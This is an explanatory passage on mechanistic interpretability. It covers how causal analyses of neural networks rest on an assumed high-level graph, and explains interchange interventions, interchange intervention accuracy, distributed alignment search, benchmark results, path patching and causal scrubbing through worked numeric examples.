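# How causal analyses of neural network internals depend on an assumed high-level graph

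## What a causal hypothesis about a network assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that examines what happens inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it arrives at its outputs. The explanation is often a small diagram of a few quantities that the network supposedly computes on the way to its answer, with arrows showing which quantity depends on which. To test the diagram, researchers change something inside the running network and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

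The researcher supplies the diagram. Training produces numerical weights but doesn't label which of them together compute a meaningful quantity. A test therefore starts from assumptions about what the quantities are, where the network stores them, and which parts of the network make no difference. Its result depends on those assumptions as well as on the network.

### The network's own graph

A neural network processes its input in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another. The numbers that a particular input produces are activations, and one position in the list is a neuron. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and maintain a running list of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the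 residual stream. Two kinds of component work on it. Attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer, move information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's stream separately. Both take their input from the stream and add their result back into it, so that at any depth

stream = original token embedding + sum of everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added.

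Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a head in an early layer can influence an MLP many layers later without any component in between passing the information on.

A network's computation is already a causal graph, the low-level graph, with activations as nodes and the architecture's connections as edges. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats this graph as the full causal account of how inputs become outputs, but says it is too large for anyone to read. Its size depends on what one counts as a node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five models of two to four billion parameters and counted between 234 and 1,188 nodes per model when a node was a head or a whole MLP, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when it was a single MLP neuron. The coarser count hides some of the computation,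 since the non-linear steps of a head or an MLP then stay inside the node, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out.

### Rules, arrows and interventions

A causal graph needs more than nodes and arrows. Each variable also has a rule, its structural equation, which gives its value from the values of the variables that point to it. A simple case comes from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A network receives three numbers and outputs their sum. A person doing the task might add the first two and then the third, and one can guess that the network does likewise:

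S = x1 + x2

output = S + x3

These two equations form a high-level graph, the small causal graph that a researcher proposes as an account of what the network computes. Its arrows run from x1 and x2 to S, and from S and x3 to the output. Researchers also propose such graphs for full language models. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) represents both Meta's language model Llama and the hypotheses about how it adds as causal models.

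An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the input (1, 2, 3), the graph gives S = 3 and an output of 6. Setting S to 9 gives an output of 9 + 3 = 12, although x1 and x2 still add up to 3.

The equations determine the arrows. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses a definition in which one variable depends on another if changing the second changes the first under at least one setting of all the remaining variables. One such setting is enough to establish an arrow, but leaving an arrow out is a much larger claim because it must hold for every setting.

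### A mechanism in full view

Causal research in medicine or economics has to infer causes from partial observations, and many of the relevant variables cannot be manipulated in experiments. Networks have neither problem. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues describe them as "completely closed and controlled systems". A researcher can record every activation, set any of them to any value, and then run the rest of the computation exactly. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes this as something of a paradox, since one can follow every multiplication that led to an output and still be unable to answer the questions people ask about the model, such as whether it treats all groups fairly.

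The set of higher-level variables is missing, and a bad choice of variable can spoil an otherwise sound experiment. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives an example from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol led to more disease, while others found the reverse. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Setting it to a given level was therefore not a single intervention, since two diets could raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the patient.

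### When a small graph describes a large one

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this diagnosis into a formal condition. It requires two translations. One, written τ, turns a state of the detailed system into a state of the simple one. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the detailed system into an intervention on the simple one. The simple model is then an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention i that the researcher allows,

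τ(result of i in the detailed system) = result of ω(i) in the simple system.

Mathematicians say that the two routes commute. Applied to a network, this means that intervening in the network and then translating the result must lead to the same place as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the high-level graph. When it holds for every allowed intervention, the high-level graph is a causal abstraction of the network. (The original definition compares probability distributions. A trained network run without randomness gives one outcome per input, so there one compares single outcomes.)

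Beckers and Halpern showed that the condition is too weak. They took two unrelated models, gave each a single possible starting condition, and allowed no intervention except doing nothing. With a suitable τ, each model counted as an exact transformation of the other. The condition rules out less when one considers fewer interventions and starting conditions. Likewise, testing a hypothesis about a network with only a few swaps rules out little. They also objected to letting the researcher choose ω freely, because a convenient choice can hide real differences between the models. In their stricter definitions, τ determines ω.

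Most work on networks builds on the strictest of these, constructive abstraction, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes as perhaps the paradigmatic notion. It sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftovers. Beckers and Halpern's recurring example is an election with 99 voters in three blocs of 33, where the high-level model keeps only the three bloc totals and the winner. Setting all 33 votes in a bloc corresponds to setting that bloc's total, but setting only voter 3's vote has no high-level counterpart, because the total still depends on the other 32. Likewise, setting a single neuron has no high-level counterpart when it belongs to a group that jointly represents one variable.

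*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) adapted the scheme to networks and extended it to variables spread across many neurons. The alignment map is the function that links activations, or directions among them, to each high-level variable. Those not linked to any high-level variable are called unmapped variables.

Commuting can check a graph somebody already has, but it gives little help in finding one. Rubenstein and colleagues say they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a system. There is always at least one useless candidate, since any circuit is an interpretation of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Several incompatible graphs may also fit the same evidence, which is called non-identifiability.

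### Five commitments

Before running any test, then, a researcher has committed to five things:

- the variables of the high-level graph
- the arrows between them, with a rule for each variable
- the missing arrows
- the irrelevance of the unmapped variables
- the kind of alignment map allowed

Choosing S as a variable assumes that the network does not use x1 and x2 separately once it has computed their sum. This assumption is safe in principle for addition. It would fail if the task were x1 · x2 + x3, since (1, 4) and (2, 3) have the same sum but different products. Beckers and Halpern warn more generally against merging variables into a total when different settings with the same total lead to different outcomes. The choice of S, combined with the arrows and rules, then yields numerical predictions.

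The arrows missing from a high-level graph are also assumptions, and they are easy to overlook. In the adding network every input feeds every hidden neuron, so the low-level graph has an edge from x3 to whatever site holds S, but the high-level graph has no arrow from x3 to S. Geiger and colleagues (2021) consider it an advantage of constructive abstraction that the high-level graph may be far sparser than the network, and they allow that activations at the site may correlate with x3. Under the hypothesis, this trace of x3 makes no difference to how later parts of the network use the site. The high-level graph also has no direct arrow from x1 to the output, which amounts to claiming that x1 affects the output only through S.

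The word "irrelevant" needs some care when it comes to unmapped variables, because they go on working during the test. In an example from Geiger and colleagues (2025), a small network computes the larger of two positive numbers with three hidden neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

h3 = x1 + x2

output = ½(h1 + h2 + h3)

A researcher may drop h3 from the high-level graph, but must then account for its influence by changing the output rule to ½(h1 + h2 + x1 + x2) and adding arrows directly from x1 and x2 to the output. Without those arrows, the graph would be false. A graph of the adding network can be false for a different reason. Suppose an unmapped neuron holds a second copy of x1 + x2, and the output uses the average of the two copies. The network still computes every sum correctly when no one intervenes. But if a researcher runs it on the input (1, 2, 3) and replaces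 the value 3 in the mapped copy with 9, the average rises only to 6, and the network outputs 9 where the graph predicts 12.

The last assumption is about how the network stores its variables. Swapping whole neurons assumes that a variable sits in a particular set of them, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes, but it may not. Geiger and colleagues (2025) construct a network in which two neurons hold x1 and x2 on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so the first neuron carries roughly 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2 and the second −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2. If the base input is x1 = x2 = 1 and a researcher tries to set x1 to 0 by copying the first neuron's activation from a run on (0, 1), the rest of the network receives the equivalent of x1 = 0.12 and x2 = 0.68 instead of the intended x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Letting the alignment map rotate the axes removes the problem, and distributed alignment search learns such rotations,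 but allowing them is still an assumption. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Parasite Features* that the class of maps a researcher permits reflects a view of how networks encode concepts.

After all this is settled, a researcher still has to choose the site. The number of possible alignments in a current model is "astronomically large", according to the Stanford AI Lab post, because any part of a representation, or any set of parts, is a candidate.

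### A test that separates two accounts, and one that cannot

Suppose a researcher suspects that a particular hidden site in the network that adds three numbers holds S = x1 + x2. The network's outputs alone can't confirm this, because a network that first adds x2 and x3 gives the same answer on every input. To test the hypothesis, the researcher has to swap in the site's value from a different input and check how the output changes.

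The researcher alters the network's run on one input, the base, using an activation from its run on another, the source. Here the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 9). In the high-level graph, the source gives S = 4 + 5 = 9, and putting that value into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the activation at the suspected site from the source run into the base run. If the site holds x1 + x2, the network outputs 12. If it holds x2 + x3 instead, the copied value is 5 + 9 = 14, and the network adds the base's x1 to get 15.

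If the last number of the source is 6 instead of 9, a site that stores x1 + x2 still leads to 9 + 3 = 12, but a site that stores x2 + x3 now leads to 11 + 1 = 12 as well. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues uses these inputs to illustrate the calculation. The Stanford AI Lab post works better because it uses a base of (1, 3, 5), for which the two sites lead to different totals.

| Base | Source | Site holds x1 + x2 | Site holds x2 + x3 | Site holds x1 + x3 |
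|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 3, 5) | (4, 5, 6) | 14 | 12 | 13 |

If a site holds the sum of two inputs, replacing its base value with its source value changes the output by the combined difference in those inputs. The sums x1 + x2 and x2 + x3 share x2, so a swap can distinguish them only if x1 and x3 change by different amounts. From (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6), each input rises by 3, so swapping the sum of any two inputs raises the output by 6, whichever pair the site holds.

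Geiger and colleagues require the network and graph to agree on all pairs of inputs, not just one. With digits from 0 to 9 there are a million ordered pairs, and x1 and x3 change by the same amount in 67,000 of them. A network that keeps x2 + x3 at the site would match the wrong graph only on those pairs. Its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which network and graph agree, would therefore be 6.7 per cent, which would reveal the error. Nobody can run every pair of inputs through a language model, so the result depends on which pairs the researcher samples. If x1 and x3 always changed by the same amount in the sample, the same network would score 100 per cent.

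## Proposing a graph and testing it by swapping activations

The researcher tests the three-number network with an interchange intervention, making the same swap in the network and in the high-level graph and comparing the two outputs. Activation patching is the swap in the network alone, which a researcher can do with or without a graph to predict its effect. Geiger and colleagues (2021) divide the work into three stages: formulating a graph, searching for an alignment, and verifying it with interchange interventions. Researchers make most of the assumptions in the first two stages, before any evidence from inside the network bears on them.

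### From an algorithm to a prediction

The researcher begins by writing an algorithm for the task as a graph. Ideas for it often come from linguistics and cognitive science, and sometimes from the program that generated the data. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because one can always add useless steps to an algorithm that works. The choice of intermediate variables is still an assumption at this point.

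The researcher next chooses a site, which in a transformer is usually the residual stream at one layer and one token. The researcher doesn't need to know beforehand which activation represents "S = 9". By convention, whatever activation the site takes on the input (4, 5, 9) stands for the value that the graph gives S on that input. Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that this convention can fail. If (4, 5, 9) and (1, 2, 3) produced identical activations at the site, one activation would have to stand for both 9 and 3, so the site could not hold S. The choice of site is another assumption, but it is easy to revise. Researchers usually try many sites and report the highest score.

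The researcher then draws pairs of base and source inputs. The replacement activation has to come from a real run, because the convention defines meanings only for activations that some input produces. Many studies discard inputs that the network answers wrongly, so their accounts cover only how the network gets answers right.

For each pair, the researcher first makes the swap using only the graph. This gives the counterfactual output, which is the answer the base would have if its S had come from the source. The researcher then makes the swap in the network and compares the two outputs. Only this comparison tests anything, and it tests all the earlier choices together. A mismatch may therefore mean that the graph is wrong, or that the graph is correct but S was matched to the wrong site in the network.

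### Interchange intervention accuracy

Let N(b, s) be the network's output on base b when the site's activation comes from source s, and let G(b, s) be the graph's output on b when S comes from s. For a sample of pairs,

IIA = (number of pairs with N(b, s) = G(b, s)) / (number of pairs).

If every input serves as its own source, the swap changes nothing and IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy on the task.

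The table applies the formula to five pairs, with the graph S = x1 + x2 and output = S + x3. The last three columns describe three networks that all add correctly when no one intervenes. In the first, the tested site holds x1 + x2. In the second it holds x1 alone, and later layers add x2 and x3. In the third, no later layer uses the site at all.

| Base | Source | Graph predicts | Site holds x1 + x2 | Site holds x1 | Site unused |
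|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| (2, 5, 1) | (7, 5, 0) | 13 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| (6, 1, 4) | (3, 4, 8) | 11 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| (0, 8, 2) | (5, 1, 6) | 8 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| (9, 4, 7) | (2, 4, 2) | 13 | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| **IIA** | | | **100%** | **40%** | **20%** |

The site that holds only x1 matches the graph whenever base and source have the same x2. The unused site matches on only the third pair, where S is 7 in both inputs and so the graph predicts no change. Over all one million pairs of inputs with digits from 0 to 9, the three networks would match the graph on 100, 10 and 6.7 per cent of pairs.

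An unused site scores much higher when the task has few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the graph may predict no change for half of the pairs, so a site that does not affect the output would score about 50 per cent. Geiger and colleagues (2021) therefore gave special attention to "impactful" pairs, in which the swap changes the graph's output.

### Learning where a variable is stored

Swapping whole neurons fails when variables share them, as in the network with tilted axes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions to swap.

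They illustrate the remedy with a small network, also tilted by 20 degrees, that computes whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

answer "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 > 0

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). A graph with one variable for each input predicts that replacing the base's first variable with the source's will change the output to true. Copying h1 from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still outputs false. If the researcher instead rotates the axes back, swaps the first coordinate and undoes the rotation, the sum becomes 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08 and the network outputs true.

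In two dimensions one can work out the angle by hand. DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent, the same method of small repeated corrections that trains networks:

1. Freeze the network's weights and pick a site, whose activation is a list h of d numbers.
2. Start with a random rotation R, a d × d orthogonal matrix. The product Rh describes the same activation in new coordinates.
3. Choose k, the number of new coordinates to reserve for the variable.
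4. For a base b and a source s, take the first k coordinates from Rh_s and the other d − k from Rh_b. Rotate the combined list back and run the rest of the network.
5. Run the same swap in the graph and use its output as the label. The loss for the pair is −log p, where p is the probability that the network now gives to that label.
6. Adjust R to reduce the loss over many pairs.
7. Fix R and compute IIA.

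The labels in step 5 are the outputs the graph predicts after a swap, so they are often wrong answers to the base question. A different graph would label the same pairs differently and lead to a different R. DAS therefore takes the graph, the site and k as given, and assumes that a variable occupies a linear subspace. It tests whether swapping activations in some subspace of that size makes the network behave as the graph predicts. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because gradient descent may have missed a subspace that exists. The 2023 study trained each rotation from three random starts and reported the best result.

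For a layer of 768 neurons, Geiger and colleagues (2023) estimate that testing every set of 32 neurons would take about 2 × 10^58 seconds, while DAS took about 18 minutes. They also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. So in a large enough network, DAS can find some usable structure that training did not put there.

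Step 3 leaves the researcher to guess k, and trying every value from 1 to d is impractical in a large model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the guess with a learned quantity and called the result Boundless DAS. Each variable j gets a stretch of the rotated coordinates between two adjustable boundaries, b_j and b_(j+1). Coordinate i then comes from the source in the proportion

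m_i = sigmoid((i − b_j)/β) · sigmoid((b_(j+1) − i)/β),

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The proportion is near 1 between the boundaries and near 0 outside them. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the edges, and for the final test every m_i is exactly 0 or 1. The graph still supplies the labels.

### How researchers chose their graphs

The first large case study, by Geiger and colleagues in 2021, concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from templates. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The program that labelled the pairs works up a tree, comparing single words first, then phrases, then whole sentences. The researchers took their high-level graph from this program.

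They tested the tree one variable at a time, using 14 smaller graphs that each kept a single intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases. For each graph, they tried a limited set of sites in 11 layers of BERT, a Google language model that they had trained further on the task. BERT labelled 88.5 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 46.3 per cent for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word.

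Their score was stricter than IIA. They took 1,000 examples, ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, agreed with the graph. At least one of those swaps had to be impactful. BERT had a substantial group for almost all of the 14 variables, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a quantity from activations. The probes could predict the noun-phrase relation at nearly every site, but swaps showed that only a few of those sites influenced the answer as the graph predicts.

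The training data included phrases from every level of the tree, labelled with the values of the graph's intermediate variables. This weakens the conclusion that BERT learned the structure by itself. Without these extra examples, its test accuracy fell to 54.5 per cent.

The 2023 studies set several graphs against one another on each task. Every graph in the table solves its task perfectly.

| Task | Intermediate variables in the graph | Best IIA |
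|---|---|---|
| Equality of pairs | whether each of the two pairs matches | 100% |
| | whether the left pair matches | 99% |
| | identity of the first object | 55% |
| Word entailment | negation, and the relation between two words | 100% |
| | the relation between two words | 100% |
| | identity of one word | 96% |
| Price range | whether the price is above the lower limit | 85% or more |
| | the same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 85% or more |
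| | midpoint of the range | about 72% |
| | the range as a single variable | about 72% |

In the equality task, which comes from psychology, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that a small network trained on this task computes the two comparisons as separate intermediate values, as people presumably do. A graph with only the left comparison also scores well. This is consistent with the finding because the smaller graph is the full graph with one variable left out, so it must be true if the full graph is.

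In the word-entailment task, two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and a negation reverses the answer. A second rotation split the subspace found for the relation between the two words into parts that held each word's identity, with an IIA of 98 per cent. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, which is how a graph with a variable for the relation could score 100 per cent. The same check on the equality network scored 51 per cent, about chance, so this network stores the comparison itself.

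Wu and colleagues moved to a general-purpose model, Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if a price fell within a given range. Suppose the base gives a range of $2 to $6 and a price of $1, and the source gives a range of $3 to $8 and a price of $9. The right answer to both is no, but the source price is above its lower limit and the base price is below its upper limit. If Alpaca checks the lower limit separately, moving the result of that check from source to base should make it say yes. Alpaca answered 85 per cent of ordinary questions correctly and passed these tests about as often. Wu and colleagues concluded that it checks the two limits separately, and they found that the alignment held when they changed the inputs and instructions.

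### Graphs in a shared benchmark

By 2025 such graphs had become the basis for comparing methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, fixed a graph and a set of input pairs for each of several tasks. Entrants submit only the alignment, so the benchmark takes the graphs as given. They are:

- **Multiple choice:** find the position of the right answer, then look up the letter at that position. One set of questions asks about the colours of objects and another about school science.
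- **Two-digit addition:** add the ones digits, carry a one if necessary, then add the tens.
- **Facts about cities:** keep separate variables for a city's country, continent and language.
- **Indirect objects:** in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", keep one variable for which name is repeated and another for its position.

The multiple-choice pairs show how a good choice of source can separate two variables, the answer's position and its letter. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the second is right, while the source question labels them W to Z and the fourth is right. Moving the position into the base should produce D, and moving the letter should produce Z. If both questions used the letters A to D, either swap would produce D.

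The next table gives IIA in per cent at the best layer for Google's Gemma-2 (two billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (eight billion). For comparison, it includes the result of swapping the whole activation vector, which requires no search for a subspace.

| Variable | Gemma-2, DAS | Gemma-2, whole vector | Llama-3.1, DAS | Llama-3.1, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colours | 93 | 77 | 91 | 68 |
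| Answer letter, colours | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answer position, science | 88 | 74 | 84 | 72 |
| Answer letter, science | 94 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Carried one | 35 | 35 | 65 | 45 |
| Continent | 85 | 62 | 83 | 62 |
| Country | 67 | 57 | 64 | 53 |
| Language | 70 | 56 | 70 | 57 |

The near-perfect scores for the answer letter are the least informative, because copying the entire vector does as well. For the answer's position and the facts about cities, DAS scores between 10 and 23 points higher than copying the whole vector, which is better evidence that a separate variable exists. These results are for the best layer, and the 93 in the first row drops to 77 when averaged over layers. Mueller and colleagues describe the carry result as chance for Gemma-2 and a faint sign of success for Llama-3.1, and whether these models have a carry variable is disputed. The indirect-object graph predicts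 how strongly GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, favors one name over the other, so its score is a squared error. DAS reduced the error from 2.45 to 2.20 for the position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name.

Swapping activations can locate a variable without revealing the algorithm that uses it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used DAS to study how Llama-3.1 answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. At the last token, the researchers could swap the starting month and the number of months with over 95 per cent accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18, and they could swap the answer immediately after it. This places the calculation in that MLP, but a model that counts around a 12-month circle would need the same three variables as one that computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

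To test whether Llama counts in a circle or adds first and then converts the sum to a month, the researchers needed a variable for the sum before conversion. They moved the contents of the answer subspace from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. If the model counted in a circle, a sum such as 14 would never appear. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the model gave the full sum or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. They concluded that Llama adds in base 10 and converts afterwards, although it represents the months in a circle.

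### Scores between chance and 100 per cent

A partial score should be compared with both the score a swap would get without the right subspace and the model's accuracy on the task. Wu and colleagues estimated the first by replacing the learned rotation with a random one, which gave about 50 per cent for the two graphs that check a limit and about 60 per cent for the other two. Task accuracy, which was 85 per cent for Alpaca, matters because a model that makes mistakes on ordinary inputs will usually make them after a swap too. The two losing graphs reached 72 per cent, nearly half the distance from 60 to 85. Wu and colleagues call them inaccurate, which is reasonable given that the two winning graphs reached the model's task accuracy. If they had tried only the midpoint graph, the same 72 per cent might have looked like partial success.

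The average also doesn't show which swaps failed. Suppose a graph scores 70 per cent. The network may follow it on some inputs and do something else on the rest. It may follow the graph on every input, but some swaps fail because the subspace is imprecise. Or the graph may be wrong but agree with the right one on 70 per cent of the sampled pairs, as the x1 site did on two pairs out of five. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether such a result is mostly a success or whether the graph could be "a completely misleading explanation". IIA alone cannot distinguish these cases, and some errors go undetected even when the score is perfect.

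Geiger and colleagues (2025) treat IIA as one of a family of measures for summarising the swaps. The researcher chooses how to compare two outputs, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the results. IIA counts exact matches and averages them. Under a worst-case measure, a single failure would be enough to reject a graph. The approach in the 2021 study was close to this, since it involved finding groups of examples without any failures, a criterion that Pîslar and colleagues consider too rigid.

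### Different graphs for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues propose a compromise in which each graph has to account for only some of the inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (X, Y and Z) without error. They tested seven graphs, each with one intermediate variable: X, Y or Z alone, the sum of any two, or the sum of all three. The last graph is trivial and always scores 100 per cent, because it requires only that something in the layer determines the answer.

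Up to layer 4, DAS could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it could locate only their total. In between, no graph except the trivial one fitted all the inputs, though X + Y and Z alone came closest. The researchers attribute X + Y's lead to token order, since GPT-2 can attend to X while processing Y, but not to Z, which comes later.

A combined graph switches between algorithms depending on the input. It might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and go straight to the total for anything larger. To build one, the researchers ran swaps between all 1,000 possible inputs for each graph and set a minimum IIA. Their algorithm then looked for the largest set of inputs on which any one graph met the minimum, assigned those inputs to that graph, and repeated the search on the remainder. Inputs that no graph could explain went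 to the trivial one. The strength of the combined hypothesis is

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial graph / all inputs).

Raising the minimum IIA lowers the strength, because fewer inputs qualify. At layer 7 of the adding network, combined graphs explained more inputs than single ones when the minimum was between 90 and 100 per cent, but not when it was 80 per cent.

A second task asked for the truth value of short logical formulas with "and", "or" and "not", and had only 64 possible inputs. When the required accuracy was 100 per cent, no single graph explained more than half of the inputs at layer 10, but one combination of two graphs explained 75 per cent and another explained 88 per cent. When the required accuracy was 80 per cent, every graph explained all 64 inputs by itself, so a researcher who accepted that accuracy would have had no grounds for choosing among them.

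The strength figure does not account for how the algorithm forms its groups. The algorithm groups inputs according to which swaps succeeded, so high accuracy within a group partly results from that selection. It also does not explain why an input belongs to one group rather than another. A rule such as "X is at most 3" would explain this, and one could test it on inputs not used to form the groups.

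## Testing single routes and whole hypotheses: path patching and causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention on S replaces one site and leaves everything else at its base value, so it barely tests whether the unmapped variables are irrelevant. Suppose a network holds S = x1 + x2 at one site and a spare copy of x3 in an unmapped neuron u, and computes

output = S + 2·x3 − u.

Since u equals x3 on every input, the network adds correctly, and every swap of S produces the total that the high-level graph predicts. IIA is therefore 100 per cent, even though the output depends on a neuron that the graph omits. Two methods can expose such omissions. Path patching changes the values sent along chosen routes through the network. Causal scrubbing replaces, in a single run, every activation that should be replaceable if the hypothesis is true.

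### Patching one route at a time

Take a graph with three nodes: an input x, a hidden value h = 2x, and an output y = h + x. The input reaches the output directly and also through h. To separate the two routes, give each its own copy of the input:

y = 2·x_a + x_b

Here x_a feeds the route through h and x_b feeds the direct route. If both copies hold the same number, this is the original computation. If they differ, the output shows what one route contributes. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source:

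| Sent through h | Sent directly | Output | Change | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | | base run |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | direct effect |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 | indirect effect |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 9 | total effect |

The two effects add up to the total because y is a sum. If y were the product h·x, each effect would be 6 and the total 30, leaving a remainder of 18. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) assigns such a remainder to a third part, the interaction.

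In a real network the routes branch many times. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to measure what one attention head passes to another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes:

1. Find every node whose output goes to more than one place. Give each destination its own copy of that node and of everything before it, until each route starts from its own copy of the input.
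2. List the routes that matter under the hypothesis.
3. Feed the base input to those routes and the source input to all the others.
4. Measure how far the output moves from the ordinary base run, and average this over many pairs.

They illustrate the copying with a two-layer network in which each layer adds its result to the stream. The first layer f0 turns x into A = x + f0(x), and the output is A + f1(A). Written out with one copy of the input per route, this becomes

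output = x_a + f0(x_b) + f1(x_c + f0(x_d)).

A researcher may believe that both layers matter but that f1 does not depend on what f0 adds. The researcher can test this by changing only x_d, but not by patching the whole of f0, because f0 also feeds the output directly.

The score compares the average movement in step 4 with the movement when every route receives the source:

proportion explained = (1 − movement under the hypothesis / movement when all routes change) × 100%.

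Path patching is well suited to testing missing arrows. The graph for three-number addition has no direct arrow from x1 or x2 to the output, so if a researcher sends different values of x1 and x2 along every route that avoids the site of S, the output should stay the same. The output will change if the network averages two copies of S and the graph includes only one. On the base (1, 2, 3), sending 4 and 5 to the unmapped copy raises that copy from 3 to 9 and the average from 3 to 6, so the network outputs 9 instead of 6. The graph also has no arrow from x3 to S. To test this, a researcher sends a different x3 only along the routes that pass through the site. The output will change if later layers use the trace of x3 there.

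Such a test measures a direct connection only if the researcher holds the other components fixed. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that lets them change, so its score for a pair of heads includes influence that passes through components in between. Even a good score shows only that the listed routes are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components whose outputs are combined by majority vote. Any set of routes that includes a majority of these components would score perfectly, even though the others also contribute.

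According to *APP* (2025), path patching is now one of the most widely used ways of finding circuits, the subsets of a network's components that produce a particular behaviour.

### What to put in place of an irrelevant activation

To test whether a component is irrelevant, a researcher has to replace its activation. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation with its value on another input chosen at random.

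The choice between resampling, zero ablation and mean ablation can decide the result. For example, a neuron might be +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, while a later layer uses only its square. The square is always 1, so it carries no information about the input. Resampling the neuron leaves the square at 1, which correctly shows that the neuron's information is irrelevant. Zero and mean ablation both set the neuron to 0, which gives the later layer a value it never otherwise receives.

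*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling mainly because a network may need a component's activations to look normal even when it doesn't need any information in them about the current input. Resampling removes that information while keeping the activations normal.

The replacement input also determines which information the test removes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The model continued with a number 88.1 per cent of the time. This fell to 26.9 per cent when they corrupted the input to all the attention heads with random noise, but stayed at 88.1 per cent when they used the heads' activations from a prompt with a different number. The noise removed the information that N was a number, while the second replacement removed only its value.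 *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave such choices implicit.

### Scrubbing a whole hypothesis

Path patching tests which routes matter, and causal scrubbing also tests what information they carry. The researcher supplies the low-level graph, the high-level graph, and a correspondence that assigns each high-level variable to its own node in the network. Every arrow between two variables must match an edge between their nodes. The correspondence does not specify how a node encodes its variable. If two inputs give a variable the same value, its node's activations on those inputs should be interchangeable, and causal scrubbing tests whether they are.

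A scrub works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input and note its correct answer.
2. For each mapped node that feeds the output, draw a new input that gives the node's variable the same value as the reference does.
3. For the unmapped nodes that feed the output, draw one input at random and use their activations on it.
4. Treat each mapped node in the same way, with its new input as the reference, until every route reaches the network's input.
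5. Run the network on this mixture and compare its output with the answer from step 1.

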